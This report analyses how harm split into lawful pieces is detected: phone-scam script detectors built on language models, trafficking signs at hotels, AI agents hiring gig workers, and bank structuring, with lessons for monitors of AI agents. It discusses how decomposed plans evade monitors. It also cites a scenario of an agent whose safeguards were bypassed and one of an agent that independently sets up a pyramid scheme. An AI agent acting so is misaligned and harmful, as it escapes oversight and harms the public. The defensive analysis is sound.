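A list of intents is not yet a script, because the caller might go through them in any order. Kim and colleagues therefore counted how often each intent directly followed each other one, and compared the counts with what they would expect if the order were random. The measure they used is the standardised residual:

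standardised residual = (observed count − expected count) ÷ standard deviation of the prediction error

Suppose a set of calls contains 1,000 transitions from one intent to the next. In 100 of them the first intent is asking about a suspect, and in 50 of them the second intent is announcing an arrest. If the order were random, asking about a suspect would lead directly to announcing an arrest in 100 × 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5 transitions on average. In the simplest version of the calculation, the standard deviation is the square root of this expected count, or about 2.24. If the pair occurs 30 times, the residual is (30 − 5) ÷ 2.24, or about 11. If it occurs 6 times, the residual is about 0.4. Analysts commonly treat values above 2 as unlikely to be due to chance.

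Kim and colleagues found 251 transitions between intents with a residual of at least 2, and 28 with a residual of at least 20. By chance alone, about 40 of the 1,936 possible ordered pairs of the 44 intents, or roughly 2%, would have a residual above 2, so the callers were clearly following a script. The highest residual, 74, was for the move from asking victims to state their name for the record to asking them again about the suspect and the accounts.

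However, a high residual does not make a transition suspicious, because the calculation compares scam calls with a randomly ordered version of themselves, not with honest calls. For example, callers went straight from confirming the victim's name to stating their own supposed identity 243 times, with a residual of 57, but a real police officer starts a call the same way. A detector should instead use the likelihood ratio, which is the share of scam calls that contain the transition divided by the share of honest calls that do. If four out of five scam calls and four out of five police calls contain a transition, the ratio is 1, and the transition does not help tell them apart, however large its residual.

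Other scams also have a looser order. In *Love as Bait*, Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan (2025) reviewed 50 studies of online romance scams and derived a script with nine scenes, from setting up a false profile to exploiting the victim again afterwards. Romance scammers often return to earlier scenes depending on how the victim responds, and may spend months or even years building trust. Tracking which sub-goals the scammer had achieved would therefore reveal more about such a scam than counting how often one line follows another.

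### Training the detector

Kim and colleagues then cut the scam calls into training instances. Each instance pairs part of a conversation with the correct answer, which states that the call is a scam, what the scammer says next, and what the scammer is trying to do now and will try to do next. The 571 calls produced 11,356 instances, about 20 per call. The researchers added the same number of harmless conversations, in which a real police officer summons somebody to a police station, for a total of 22,712. They used the residuals to check that the labels captured a consistent pattern and did not give them to the detector as input.

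They fine-tuned seven small open models on these instances, training them further on this one task. The models had 1 to 11 billion parameters, so they could run on a phone or a closed police network without sending private calls to an outside company. The researchers also gave the task to three commercial models without extra training. The table compares the best tuned model, EEVE-Korean, with its untuned version and the commercial models. Another language model scored the predicted lines and intents from 0 to 1, and its scores correlated well with those of two human experts.

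| Model | Accuracy | Next line | Intent | False positives | Missed scams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEVE-Korean, tuned | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| EEVE-Korean, untuned | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The last two columns appear to be shares of all test cases, since they and the accuracy add up to about 1. One untuned model that apparently called everything a scam scored 0.50 for both accuracy and false positives, which suggests that half the test cases were harmless. The false-positive rate is therefore about twice the printed figure, or roughly 2% for the tuned EEVE-Korean, 20% for GPT-4o and 66% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tuned model would meet the 10% limit that Pramod and colleagues set for monitors of AI agents,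 but all three commercial models would exceed it.

Kim and colleagues also report that fine-tuning brought average false positives down to 0.02 across the seven tuned models, compared with 0.24 across the three commercial ones. The comparison leaves out missed scams, which averaged 0.12 for the tuned models and 0.00 for the commercial ones. When these rates are doubled to give shares of the scams, the average tuned model missed about a quarter and the worst missed about half. After tuning, some models classified too many conversations as harmless. EEVE-Korean is the convincing result because it made few errors of either kind.

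According to the paper's abstract, the best model outperformed GPT-4o by 13%, but the abstract doesn't explain the figure. It is consistent with the average of four scores: accuracy, F1 (a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct), predicting the scammer's next line, and intent. EEVE-Korean averages 0.86, which is 13% higher than GPT-4o's 0.76. The figure cannot be the difference in accuracy alone, which is 8 percentage points. More than half of the gain in the average comes from predicting the scammer's next line, so the 13% is not mainly an improvement in detecting scams.

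Even the best result would mean many false alarms in everyday use. With a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 2%, a scam call is 49 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one. If one call in a thousand were a scam, there would still be about 20 false alarms for each scam caught. The number could be lower in practice, because most calls are not from the police, and a call from a friend should be easier to recognise as harmless than a police summons.

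The commercial models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, worked only from a short instruction, without examples or the script. Much stronger models have since replaced them. The results therefore do not show whether a current model with the 44 intents in its instructions would need any tuning. That question matters more for monitoring AI agents, because few kinds of misuse have hundreds of recorded cases to train on.

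### Warning the person on the phone

The researchers wanted the detector to help people during a call, so they also tested its warnings. They recruited 98 adults and report results for 90 of them, 30 in each of three groups. They told participants that they would hear a call that might be a scam or a genuine call from prosecutors, then played everyone the same simulated scam call in five stages. One group got no warnings. Another got a single warning at stage four, when the caller asks for financial information. The third saw predictions of the scammer's next line throughout the call, along with a scam warning. After each stage, participants rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that the caller was a scammer.

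| Stage | Next-line warnings | One warning | No warning | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fake case | 5.63 | 5.40 | 5.07 | 0.512 |
| 2. Victim's involvement | 5.60 | 4.77 | 4.80 | 0.159 |
| 3. Recorded interview | 4.63 | 3.87 | 4.13 | 0.346 |
| 4. Financial information | 6.27 | 6.00 | 5.23 | 0.039 |
| 5. Summons | 5.73 | 5.63 | 4.43 | 0.024 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the warnings had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the groups differed significantly only at stages four and five. Neither result would pass a stricter threshold of 0.01, which a cautious analyst might use because there were five tests.

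The scores suggest that people who had received a warning were more suspicious at the end of the call than people who had not. Kim and colleagues conclude that the next-line warnings worked better than a single warning, but the scores support this only weakly. At stages four and five, the two warned groups differed by only 0.27 and 0.10 points, and both were well above the group without warnings. They also report that a single warning had no significant effect, but that test averaged suspicion over the whole call, including three stages before the warning appeared.

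The experiment also tested the warnings at their best, because the researchers selected predictions they judged accurate. Every participant heard a scam, so the experiment could not show whether the warnings would make people distrust a real prosecutor. Its most useful finding may be that average suspicion was lowest at stage three, just before the caller asked about money. A monitor that recognised the script by then would help people when they were least suspicious.

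### Did the model learn the script or the wording?

The test results fit two explanations for EEVE-Korean's high accuracy. It may have learned the order of the scammer's aims, in which case it should recognise a new version of the scam in different words. Or it may have learned the phrases these callers use, in which case it would stop working once they changed those phrases.

Some details of the data make the second one plausible. The two harmless conversations printed in the paper are almost the same. In both, a sergeant with the same name calls about drunk driving, arranges a Friday visit and asks the person to bring identification. If the rest are similar, a model could do well by relying on words such as "drunk driving", or on the fact that harmless conversations are complete while scam conversations are cut off in the middle. Kim and colleagues also do not describe how they divided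 the calls between training and testing. If pieces of one call ended up in both sets, the model could have recognised the call itself.

A follow-up study, *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (Kim, Gim and colleagues, 2026), suggests how much the results depend on the choice of harmless calls. It used 14,030 real scam calls and a wider range of harmless conversations, including financial consultations, everyday talk and simulated calls from the police. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 0.97, against 0.99 for the best tuned models, narrowing the gap from 8 points to 2. But GPT-4o still wrongly flagged 38 of the 1,426 harmless conversations, while the best tuned models flagged 4. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 351.

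In this follow-up's detection task, models only had to decide whether a conversation was a scam. The correct answers did not include the scammer's intent or next line, yet the best models did as well as the best one in SCRIPTMIND. The two studies used different data, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it raises doubts about whether the script labels were necessary for detection. To find out, researchers would need to train the same model twice on the same calls, once with the script labels and once without.

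In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models can follow a scam as it develops. They used language models to reconstruct 11,573 conversations, covering 20 kinds of scam, from reports that victims had sent to an American consumer organisation. The tested models read each conversation up to a certain point and estimated whether the scammer was about to make the final demand, such as a request for money. The main score measures how well a model ranks the moments just before the final demand above other moments. Guessing would score 50%, and a perfect ranking 100%.

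A baseline that used only the number of rounds that had passed scored 77.6%. Four large language models without extra training did worse, scoring between 63.3% and 69.9%. The best trained model, BERT, reached 83.4%, but a much simpler model that used which words appeared, but not their order, reached 81.1%. Most of the trained models' gain over the baseline could therefore have come from vocabulary.

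The large models could predict roughly what scammers do. When Sun and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to predict the rest of a conversation, it recovered 79% of the scammer's later actions with no limit on how many it could list, and 64% when it had to give the exact number. Predicting what usually happens in a scam seems easier than judging how far a particular scam has got, but a monitor that has to act within the harm window needs to do both.

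Researchers could use two sets of calls to test whether a model has learned the script or only the wording. The first set would keep the order of the scammer's aims but change the words, the supposed institution and the story. A model that had learned the script should still recognise these calls as scams. The second set would contain honest calls that use much of the same vocabulary, such as a bank's fraud department asking a customer about a suspicious account. Such a call resembles the scam more closely than a summons for drunk driving does, because the bank also introduces itself, describes a crime involving the customer's account and may freeze it.

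A detector that passed both tests would still have an easier task than a monitor of AI agents. The detector reads one complete conversation in order, whereas an agent's log may hold only part of a job, mixed with others. A phone scammer also has to ask about the victim's money, which is suspicious by itself. A plan split into subtasks may contain no request that is suspicious by itself, so the monitor would have to rely much more on how the subtasks fit together.

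## Human trafficking: ordinary services and helpers who do not know

A human trafficker can buy much of what the crime needs without saying anything suspicious, whereas a phone scammer eventually has to ask about the victim's money. Human trafficking means recruiting, moving or housing people through means such as force or deception to exploit them, most often for sex or labour. Researchers commonly divide the crime into recruitment, transport and exploitation. A trafficker may advertise a job to recruit victims, buy plane tickets to transport them, and rent a flat or hotel room to exploit them in. Websites, airlines and landlords sell these same services to thousands of honest customers.

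The United Nations definition of trafficking helps explain why these sellers notice so little. Paraskevas and Brookes (2018), in *Nodes, Guardians and Signs*, break it down into an act (such as transporting or housing someone), a means (such as force or deception) and a purpose (exploitation). Employers, airlines and landlords perform such acts every day. The means and the purpose make these acts criminal, but a business that sells one ticket or one room rarely sees either.

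Hotels are especially vulnerable to trafficking. According to a University of West London training guide for hotel managers, traffickers need temporary lodging as they move people around, and hotels offer guests privacy. Hotels also hire staff through outside agencies, some of which are dishonest. A trafficker can therefore exploit a guest at a hotel, or an agency can exploit the cleaners it supplies, without the hotel's managers knowing.

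### Two journeys through a hotel

Paraskevas and Brookes wanted to know where hotel staff could interrupt trafficking. They and their partners interviewed 29 people in the UK, Finland and Romania, including hotel executives, police officers and charity workers. They also surveyed 147 hotel managers and heads of department. Three focus groups in the UK then helped revise the results. Their members came from Hotel Watch, an anti-crime partnership between police, hotels and local councils.

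Paraskevas and Brookes map two journeys. One follows guests from reservation to check-out and mainly concerns sexual exploitation. The other follows agency workers from the hotel's search for a supplier to its payment of the agency, and concerns forced labour. They used theories about where offenders and victims meet rather than Cornish's method, but the journeys closely resemble crime scripts. Each has scenes in order, with a cast and location for every scene. The table lists some of the points where they thought staff could act.

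| Point in the journey | Who could notice | Possible sign | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation | Reservation agent | Request for a room near a fire exit | Ask the reason |
| Check-in | Front desk | One person registers for everybody | Have every guest register with photo identification |
| Stay | Housekeeping | Do-not-disturb sign in constant use | Check every room once every 24 hours |
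| Check-out | Door staff | The taxi driver who brought the guests also collects them | Note the licence and the dates |
| Agency contract | Human resources | Agency staff have no written contracts | Check the agency's background and its employees' documents |
| Arrival at work | Security | Workers never arrive independently | Chat about the journey |
| On duty | Colleagues, department head | A worker keeps apart and volunteers for too many shifts | Tell staff their legal rights, watch for signs of abuse |

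Some of these responses require no judgement about who is a trafficker. A hotel can ask every guest for identification and check every room daily. The others depend on someone noticing a sign, and most of the signs have ordinary explanations. An anxious traveller may want to sleep near a fire exit, and a worker who takes every extra shift may need the money. The participants described many of the guest signs as uncommon but still within normal behaviour, and said that staff should not interpret any sign in isolation.

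The list of signs also depends on whom the researchers asked. Police and hotel security staff mostly described how victims look, while charity workers described how they behave. The study collected these opinions without testing them, so it can't show how often the signs appear among honest guests.

Even a correct suspicion may not lead to action. One respondent's manager did not allow staff to ask about the identity of arriving guests. A head of housekeeping was delighted with her training, but said her manager would not act on her reports and she could not risk going to the police herself. Some hotels had ended the contracts of employees who put a suspicion ahead of the hotel's income. A monitor of AI agents would be equally useless if its flags went to someone who could not, or did not want to, stop a paying customer's job.

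### Seven types of trafficker

Traffickers usually recruit victims long before anyone reaches a hotel desk, and their methods vary widely. *Toward a Typology of Child Sex Traffickers* (Reid, Bilali and colleagues, 2023) covers 78 cases from a child protection unit in a mostly rural and suburban county, involving 54 traffickers and 48 victims. It describes recruitment as a script with three scenes: find, groom and exploit. Within that script, it identifies seven types of trafficker: peers and acquaintances, organised criminals, abusive relatives, manipulative romantic partners, people who pretend to be a friend, opportunists, and traffickers who work online.

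The seven types resemble tracks in Cornish's sense, because they complete the same scenes by different methods. The tactics included searching social media for victims, winning them over with promises and gifts, and trapping them with threats and violence. Some tactics were common to several types, and others belonged to only one. The early scenes give a monitor little evidence, because an abusive relative does not need to search for a victim and most gifts to children are innocent. The typology may also be fragile, because it is based on 54 traffickers from one county, an average of fewer than eight per type.

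### How common is the sign among everyone else?

Lists of signs often start from files on known victims, which can mislead anyone who uses them for detection. In Dutch police files on 137 victims of sexual exploitation, from investigations between 2007 and 2011, 86.1% of the victims lived in a place that a member of the criminal group owned or rented. This figure covers only victims whom the police found, so it does not show how reliably such housing indicates trafficking.

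As with loitering in a parking lot, the value of the sign depends on how common it is among people in similar work who are not being exploited. Housing controlled by an employer or agency would be strong evidence if 2% of them lived in it, but almost worthless if 80% did.

A less frequent sign can therefore be more useful. In the same files, 78.1% of the victims did not speak Dutch, but neither do most people who have just arrived in the Netherlands. The group had taken the travel documents of only about 32% of the victims. Very few honest employers keep a worker's passport, so taken documents are probably much better evidence of trafficking, even though this sign would miss about two victims in three.

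In *"Spotting the signs" of trafficking recruitment online*, Volodko, Cockbain and Kleinberg (2020) looked for common signs of labour trafficking in 430 advertisements on a major Lithuanian website for people seeking work abroad. They found at least one sign in 98.4% of the advertisements. They did not establish which ones came from traffickers, so the exact false-positive rate is unknown. But unless traffickers placed nearly all of the advertisements, a filter that flagged any advertisement with a sign would flag nearly every honest employer on the site. Volodko and colleagues conclude that some supposed signs may be normal in this labour market.

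### Counting the false alarms

Chisolm-Straker, Singer and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of a screening tool for labor and sex trafficking*, measured how accurately short yes-or-no questions identified trafficking among 4,127 adult emergency patients in New York City and Fort Worth, Texas. The final version has four questions, about forced work, threats at work, unsafe work and payment for sex. Each patient also completed an interview designed to last 30 to 60 minutes, whose result was treated as the correct answer. The interviews identified 48 people who had experienced trafficking at some point in their lives. The table shows how the results change as the screen requires more "yes" answers. Its patient numbers are calculated from the published rates.

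| "Yes" answers required | Trafficked patients flagged (of 48) | Other patients flagged (of 4,079) | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | about 1,160 | 4% |
| 2 | 37 | about 350 | 10% |
| 3 | 18 | about 70 | 20% |
| 4 | 11 | about 5 | 69% |

Requiring two answers instead of one lowers the false-positive rate from 28% to 9% but misses seven more victims. The new rate is just within the 10% limit that Pramod and colleagues use for monitors of AI agents, but nine in ten flags are still wrong because so few patients had experienced trafficking.

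The screen may perform worse in ordinary use than these figures suggest. The researchers took the short questions from the long interview, and the same person asked both, which probably made the results agree more often. The screen also covers trafficking at any time in a patient's life, and only three of the 36 people identified in New York were still in a trafficking situation. When one "yes" was enough to flag a patient, the screen flagged roughly 880 patients there, at most three of whom were in a trafficking situation at the time.

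A 28% false-positive rate may still be acceptable in a hospital, where a flag may lead only to a private talk with a social worker. The researchers offered every patient such a talk. In New York, 186 patients wanted one, and most of them had never experienced trafficking.

Police have tested whether hotel staff recognise and respond to signs of child sexual exploitation, but this is only half of the problem. In March 2019, plain-clothes officers in the English town of Bridgwater tried to book rooms with cash and no identification, each accompanied by a volunteer aged 14 to 16. Avon and Somerset Police's *Hotels successfully trained to spot the signs of child sexual exploitation* (2019) reports that 10 of 13 hotels agreed without asking any questions. After training, 10 of 11 refused and six phoned the police. In Essex Police's tests, 11 of 16 establishments refused, compared with less than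 a third of those tested two years earlier. Lancashire Constabulary's *Hotels Urged to Stay Vigilant as Police Tackle Child Sexual Exploitation* (2026) describes 28 test bookings, in which 10 hotels missed the signs and 12 recognised them and responded properly.

These tests suggest that training can raise recall, at least when staff see several strong signs at once. They don't measure the false-positive rate, because every booking was meant to look suspicious. A hotel that turned away every adult with a teenager would have scored perfectly. Police could measure the false-positive rate by also sending honest families, such as a father and daughter who have lost their documents, and counting how many the hotels refuse or report.

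Airlines have faced claims from families after staff mistakenly suspected parents of trafficking their children. OPB's *Southwest employee accused white mom of trafficking her Black daughter, lawsuit says* (2023) reports that, according to the mother, the accusation still affected her daughter two years later. Her lawsuit also says that flight attendants removed a white father travelling with his Black daughter from another Southwest flight in 2021. Ishara's *Family Seeks $2.35 Million From Delta After Father Wrongly Accused of Trafficking* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which a family is seeking that amount because a flight attendant reported a father on a domestic flight.

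Lawsuits contain one side's account and cannot show how often false reports happen, but they do show who may be harmed by a badly chosen sign. Paraskevas and Brookes list a difference in race between guests as a possible sign, although members of their focus groups said it would be politically incorrect to ask about it. This sign fits many mixed-race families. The law lecturer Alexandra Yelderman told Refinery29 (2019) that asking people without expertise to report anything that "seems off" invites them to act on prejudice.

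### Joining evidence that nobody holds together

Even a well-trained receptionist cannot see what happened at the airport. In one pattern from the hotel study, traffickers reserved airport hotel rooms for two or three nights, obtained travel visas and then cancelled the rooms. The hotel had a record of a reservation and a cancellation, which is normal business, and the visa office had an application from somebody with a place to stay. Only someone with both records could see that the cancellations regularly followed the visas.

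No single kind of business is involved in every case, either. Only 1.5% of the victims in the Dutch files worked in hotels. About half worked in window prostitution, a legal trade in the Netherlands in which sex workers rent rooms facing the street. Even perfectly trained hotel staff would have had little chance of meeting most of these victims at work.

To pool their evidence, the businesses would need a shared database, a reliable way to tell that two records concern the same person or vehicle, and a common way of recording signs of trafficking. Somebody with legal authority would have to receive the combined records, investigate them and report back on which suspicions were wrong. Hotel Watch does some of this on a small scale. Banks also add up a customer's transactions across branches, but they can match account numbers, while a hotel may have only a name and a taxi licence.

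Pooling also removes false alarms only if businesses make unrelated mistakes. Suppose a hotel and a taxi firm each wrongly suspect 5% of 100,000 honest guests. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 250 guests will be suspected by both. But a poor migrant worker may pay in cash, carry little luggage and share the agency's van, all for the same innocent reason. If both businesses suspect the same people, 5,000 honest guests will still be under suspicion, and the second report will seem to confirm the first.

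The measures in the hotel study include keeping records of visitors, cars and phone calls, which reduces people's privacy even when nobody is accused. One hotel's records are a minor intrusion, but records combined across a city would show whom thousands of honest people met and where. Combining records would also make mistakes last longer, because a family wrongly reported by one airline could be questioned by the next.

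Sharing the answer to one narrow question would be less intrusive. For example, a week after issuing a visa, a visa office could ask the hotel whether the traveller's reservation still stood. The hotel would not need to hand over its guest list, and an honest traveller who had changed hotels could easily explain why.

The company that runs an AI agent is better placed than a hotel to detect trafficking. If one user has the agent write a job advertisement, book flights and rent a flat, all three subtasks may be in the same log. The company can then look for connections between them without persuading other firms to share data, though it has to read honest users' plans too. It loses this advantage if the user spreads the work over several accounts or several companies' agents.

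### When an AI agent hires the helpers

AI agents can also hire people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines the legal consequences of agents hiring people through online labour platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork. Another platform, RentAHuman, lets agents post jobs directly. Jobs there have included taking photographs, tasting food and attending meetings. One job was to hand an agent's user a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona.

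The errands in a criminal plan could look just as harmless. Krook imagines a user who has bypassed an agent's safeguards and wants to carry out a terrorist attack. The agent hires different people for errands such as renting storage space, buying a backpack and buying tickets to a sporting event. Each errand is legal, and a person who does only one of them cannot know about the attack.

Under the old doctrine of innocent agency, English law treats a person who commits a crime through an unknowing helper as the perpetrator, and the helper as an instrument. In *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and, not knowing it was poisoned, gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murdering the child.

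The doctrine suits a crime with one helper and one planner who knows everything, but it fits less well when a planner divides the work among many people. The wife performed the act that killed the child, whereas somebody who buys a backpack has not carried out any part of an attack. The buyer is more like an accessory, and Krook quotes a ruling that an accessory must at least know the "essential matters" of the offence. Each hired person is therefore innocent, and the errands are a crime only when combined.

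Innocent agency also puts the blame on a person with a guilty mind, and there may be no such person behind an AI agent. If the user ordered the attack, the user is guilty. But Krook describes a user who tells an agent to make a lot of money and returns weeks later to find that it has hired people and set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the hired people may not have known about it. The law does not regard the agent as a person who can have intent, so there may be nobody to convict.

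To estimate the size of this gap, Krook considers four parties (the user, the agent, the developer and the hired person) in five scenarios. The party is clearly liable in one of the 20 outcomes, where a user deliberately directs a crime. In ten, liability depends on what the party knew or intended, or on negligence. In the other nine, the party is not liable.

The count overstates the gap. The agent accounts for five of the nine, since current law cannot hold it liable in any scenario, but a crime can still be punished when one of the four parties is innocent. Another is a user whom the police cannot identify, which is more a problem of detection than of legal doctrine. The pyramid scheme is a more convincing argument for reform, because the police could identify everyone involved and still nobody would be guilty.

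Krook proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or negligence, for users and hired people when the risk is common knowledge. Developers would be strictly liable for harm to society as a whole, and knowingly bypassing an agent's safeguards would become an offence. Krook expects courts may also come to require hired people to take reasonable care, for example when an agent asks them to accept a huge transfer of money. Such a duty seems fair when the errand is suspicious in itself, but it would do little to stop a decomposed plan, because a person hired to buy a backpack could not learn through reasonable care what the others were buying.

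Such a duty could also put the blame on the wrong person. *Operational Agency* (2026) warns that liability for an AI system's actions may fall on the nearest human, however little control that person had. After a fatal incident with an Uber self-driving test car in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver instead. The driver's job was to supervise the car, but a courier hired by an agent has no such role. Yet Krook points out that when the user is anonymous, the hired people may be the only humans the police can identify, so the police have a strong incentive to hold them responsible.

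The agent is more likely than the people it hires to hold the evidence that connects the errands. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* notes that a contractor who photographs a building raises no suspicion, but that a single agent could direct all the errands and pay for them from one wallet. The agent's log could help a monitor before the crime and a court afterwards. Krook expects that prompts and chat records could serve as evidence of the user's intent. But if the user divided the plan in private, the log will contain little more than the hired people could work out by telling each other what they did.

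## Split bank deposits: when dividing the act is itself the offence

The errands that an AI agent gives to hired helpers are harmful because of the plan they serve, but in the United States, splitting a cash deposit can itself be the crime. A person may legally deposit $27,000 in cash all at once or as three deposits of $9,000. However, splitting the deposit so that the bank will not report the money is a federal offence called structuring, even if the money was obtained legally. Banks and investigators have looked for structuring for decades, so there is an unusually long record of attempts to detect this offence, which is made up of lawful parts.

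### The $10,000 report

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks, casinos and similar businesses to report large cash transactions to the government. The Act did not specify an amount, and the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in 1972, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). A bank that takes in or pays out more than $10,000 in cash for one person in a day must file a currency transaction report, which records who handled the cash and on whose behalf but is not an accusation of a crime.

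People can avoid the report by keeping each transaction below a fixed threshold, so in 1987 the Treasury told banks to add transactions together. A bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in, or more than $10,000 out, during one business day. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* notes that this applies even if the times, places or accounts differ. The table shows how the rule applies to $27,000.

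| How the cash arrives | Does a bank file a cash report? | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| One deposit of $27,000 | Yes | Sale of a car collection |
| Three deposits of $9,000 at one bank on one day | Yes, if the bank knows they belong together | Takings from three shops with one owner |
| Three deposits of $9,000 at one bank on three days | No | A restaurant that takes $9,000 a day |
| One deposit of $9,000 at each of three banks on one day | No | A separate bank for each shop |

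The one-day limit is a compromise. A bank that added up a whole week would catch more splitting, but it would also report every shop that takes $2,500 a day, since five days' takings come to $12,500. The same trade-off applies when choosing how many hours or days of subtasks a monitor of AI agents should put together.

Adding up transactions also requires knowing which ones belong together. Some of the businesses GAO interviewed found the rules on this unclear, and some police agencies said that large reports combining the cash of unrelated people did not help them. A monitor that merged all the work on a shared office account could be equally unhelpful.

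Banks must also report splitting that the daily total misses. A bank must file a suspicious activity report when transactions total at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they are designed to evade the cash report. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act, sets out the legal definition of structuring in its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). The definition covers transactions of any amount, on any number of days, at any number of institutions and "in any manner".

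This definition resembles a scene in a crime script because it identifies structuring by its goal instead of its method, so it covers new ways of splitting deposits without a change in the law. But somebody has to work out the depositor's purpose, which the deposits do not show.

### What the depositor has to know

The U.S. law against structuring, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (31 U.S.C. 5324), applies only to people who act "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to the text on FindLaw.

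In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to prove that the depositor knew structuring was illegal. Congress responded by dropping the requirement that the offence be wilful. The government still has to prove that the person structured transactions, knew that banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, and intended to evade the report, according to *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). That report is by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

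A shopkeeper who has never heard of the report therefore cannot commit the offence, however many $9,000 deposits she makes. If she knows about the report and splits her deposits to avoid it, she can commit the offence even if she believes splitting is legal.

### Treating the pattern as proof

TIGTA's audit examined civil forfeiture cases in which IRS investigators acted mainly on the pattern of transactions. Civil forfeiture lets the government take property without convicting the owner. Investigators had to show a judge probable cause to seize the money, and the government could keep it only by showing that structuring had more likely than not occurred.

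The auditors randomly sampled 306 of the 431 investigations in which the IRS had seized property this way in fiscal years 2012 to 2014, mainly for structuring. They dropped five that did not fit and could not classify another 23. They found evidence of an illegal source or another illegal activity in only 26 of the remaining 278. The money appeared to be lawful in the other 252, or 91%. IRS investigators identified tax violations in 21 of those, which left 231 cases with no established crime except the alleged structuring. The government kept $17.1 million from these 231 cases, an average of about $74,000 per case.

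For 235 investigations, the auditors could read the warrant application or a similar document. The table shows how often particular kinds of evidence appeared.

| What the documents contained | Share of 235 |
|---|---|
| Cash transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 | 89% |
| Cash transactions on consecutive days | 86% |
| Several cash transactions on the same day | 64% |
| Interviews with bank employees about what the customer knew | 40% |
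| Same-day transactions that the bank had added up and reported | 37% |
| Some transactions over $10,000 | 29% |
| Evidence from interviewing the owner before the seizure | 3% |

The most common kinds of evidence are also normal for a busy cash business, and 210 of the 252 lawful-money cases involved businesses. The transactions over $10,000 are even evidence against structuring, because they suggest that those customers did not always mind a report. The same-day reports are weaker evidence in the owners' favour, since depositors generally do not know that the bank has added up their deposits and reported them.

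The auditors reviewed 229 interviews, and in 141 of them (62%) the owner both knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted keeping transactions under $10,000 on purpose. The 91% figure therefore does not mean that 91% of the owners were innocent of structuring. The pattern was a fairly good sign of structuring but a poor sign of any other crime. The auditors found other crimes in 47 of the 278 cases (17%), even counting tax violations. A monitor of AI agents could fail in the same way if its designers scored it on finding divided work rather than on finding harm.

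The IRS and its auditors disagreed about which of these the programme was supposed to find. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* quotes Richard Weber, the head of the IRS's criminal branch, who replied that the structuring law does not distinguish between legal and illegal money. Weber was right about the law, but the auditors judged the programme by the purpose of seizures stated in the branch's own procedures, which was to disrupt criminal enterprises.

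In 54 of the 229 interviews, owners gave explanations that investigators could have checked. For example, some said they withdrew money to buy stock, or kept deposits under $10,000 because of a limit in their insurance policy. In 43 of these cases, the auditors found no evidence that investigators had considered the explanation. In 30 investigations, owners gave reasons that were often harder to verify, such as advice from a bank employee or fear of carrying so much cash. In 39, owners acknowledged that they wanted to keep their transactions from the government.

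Investigators conducted 92% of the interviews after taking the money, so most of these explanations came too late to prevent a seizure, and the judges who approved the warrants had not heard the owners' side. The IRS said it often seized first so that owners could not move the money. Later review was also weak. Only one of the 252 owners took a case as far as a judgment, and she won because the government had missed a deadline.

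The agencies involved also had a financial interest in the outcome. Those that helped with an investigation could request up to 80% of the proceeds, and by September 2015 they had received approval for $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited in structuring cases since fiscal year 2012. The audit does not show that this money influenced anyone's decisions. Still, the agencies could gain money by acting on a suspicion, whereas the hotel managers could lose a paying guest. Ideally, whoever reviews a monitor's flags should gain nothing by confirming or dismissing them.

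The audit covers only cases where the government seized property, so it doesn't give the recall or the false-positive rate of the deposit pattern.

### Limiting seizures

The policy had begun to change before the audit appeared. In October 2014, the IRS announced that it would stop seizing money from lawful sources for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. The Justice Department announced a similar policy in March 2015. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015. In June 2016, the IRS began writing to people who had lost property. By the time of the audit, it had sent about 1,861 letters and received 454 petitions for the return of the money.

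An agency can reverse its own policy, so members of Congress also wanted a law. Money Laundering News (2017) reports that they reintroduced the RESPECT Act, a bill to limit such forfeitures, within days of the audit. Congress put a version of it into the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, which lets the IRS seize structured money only if it came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to hide another crime. Structuring lawful money is still an offence, but the IRS can no longer seize it based on the pattern of deposits alone.

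### Twenty million reports a year

In October 2025, FinCEN and four other regulators gave banks similar advice about reporting. Deposits at or near $10,000 are not enough to require a suspicious activity report. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the cash report. The guidance restates existing law, and banks may still use automated monitoring. FinCEN said the aim was to spare banks work that does not give investigators information they need.

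The guidance also confirms that banks need not record why they decided against filing a report. This saves time, but it makes missed cases harder to study later. A company that monitors AI agents would do better to keep a short record of the flags it dismisses, so that it can check whether its reviewers dismiss the right ones.

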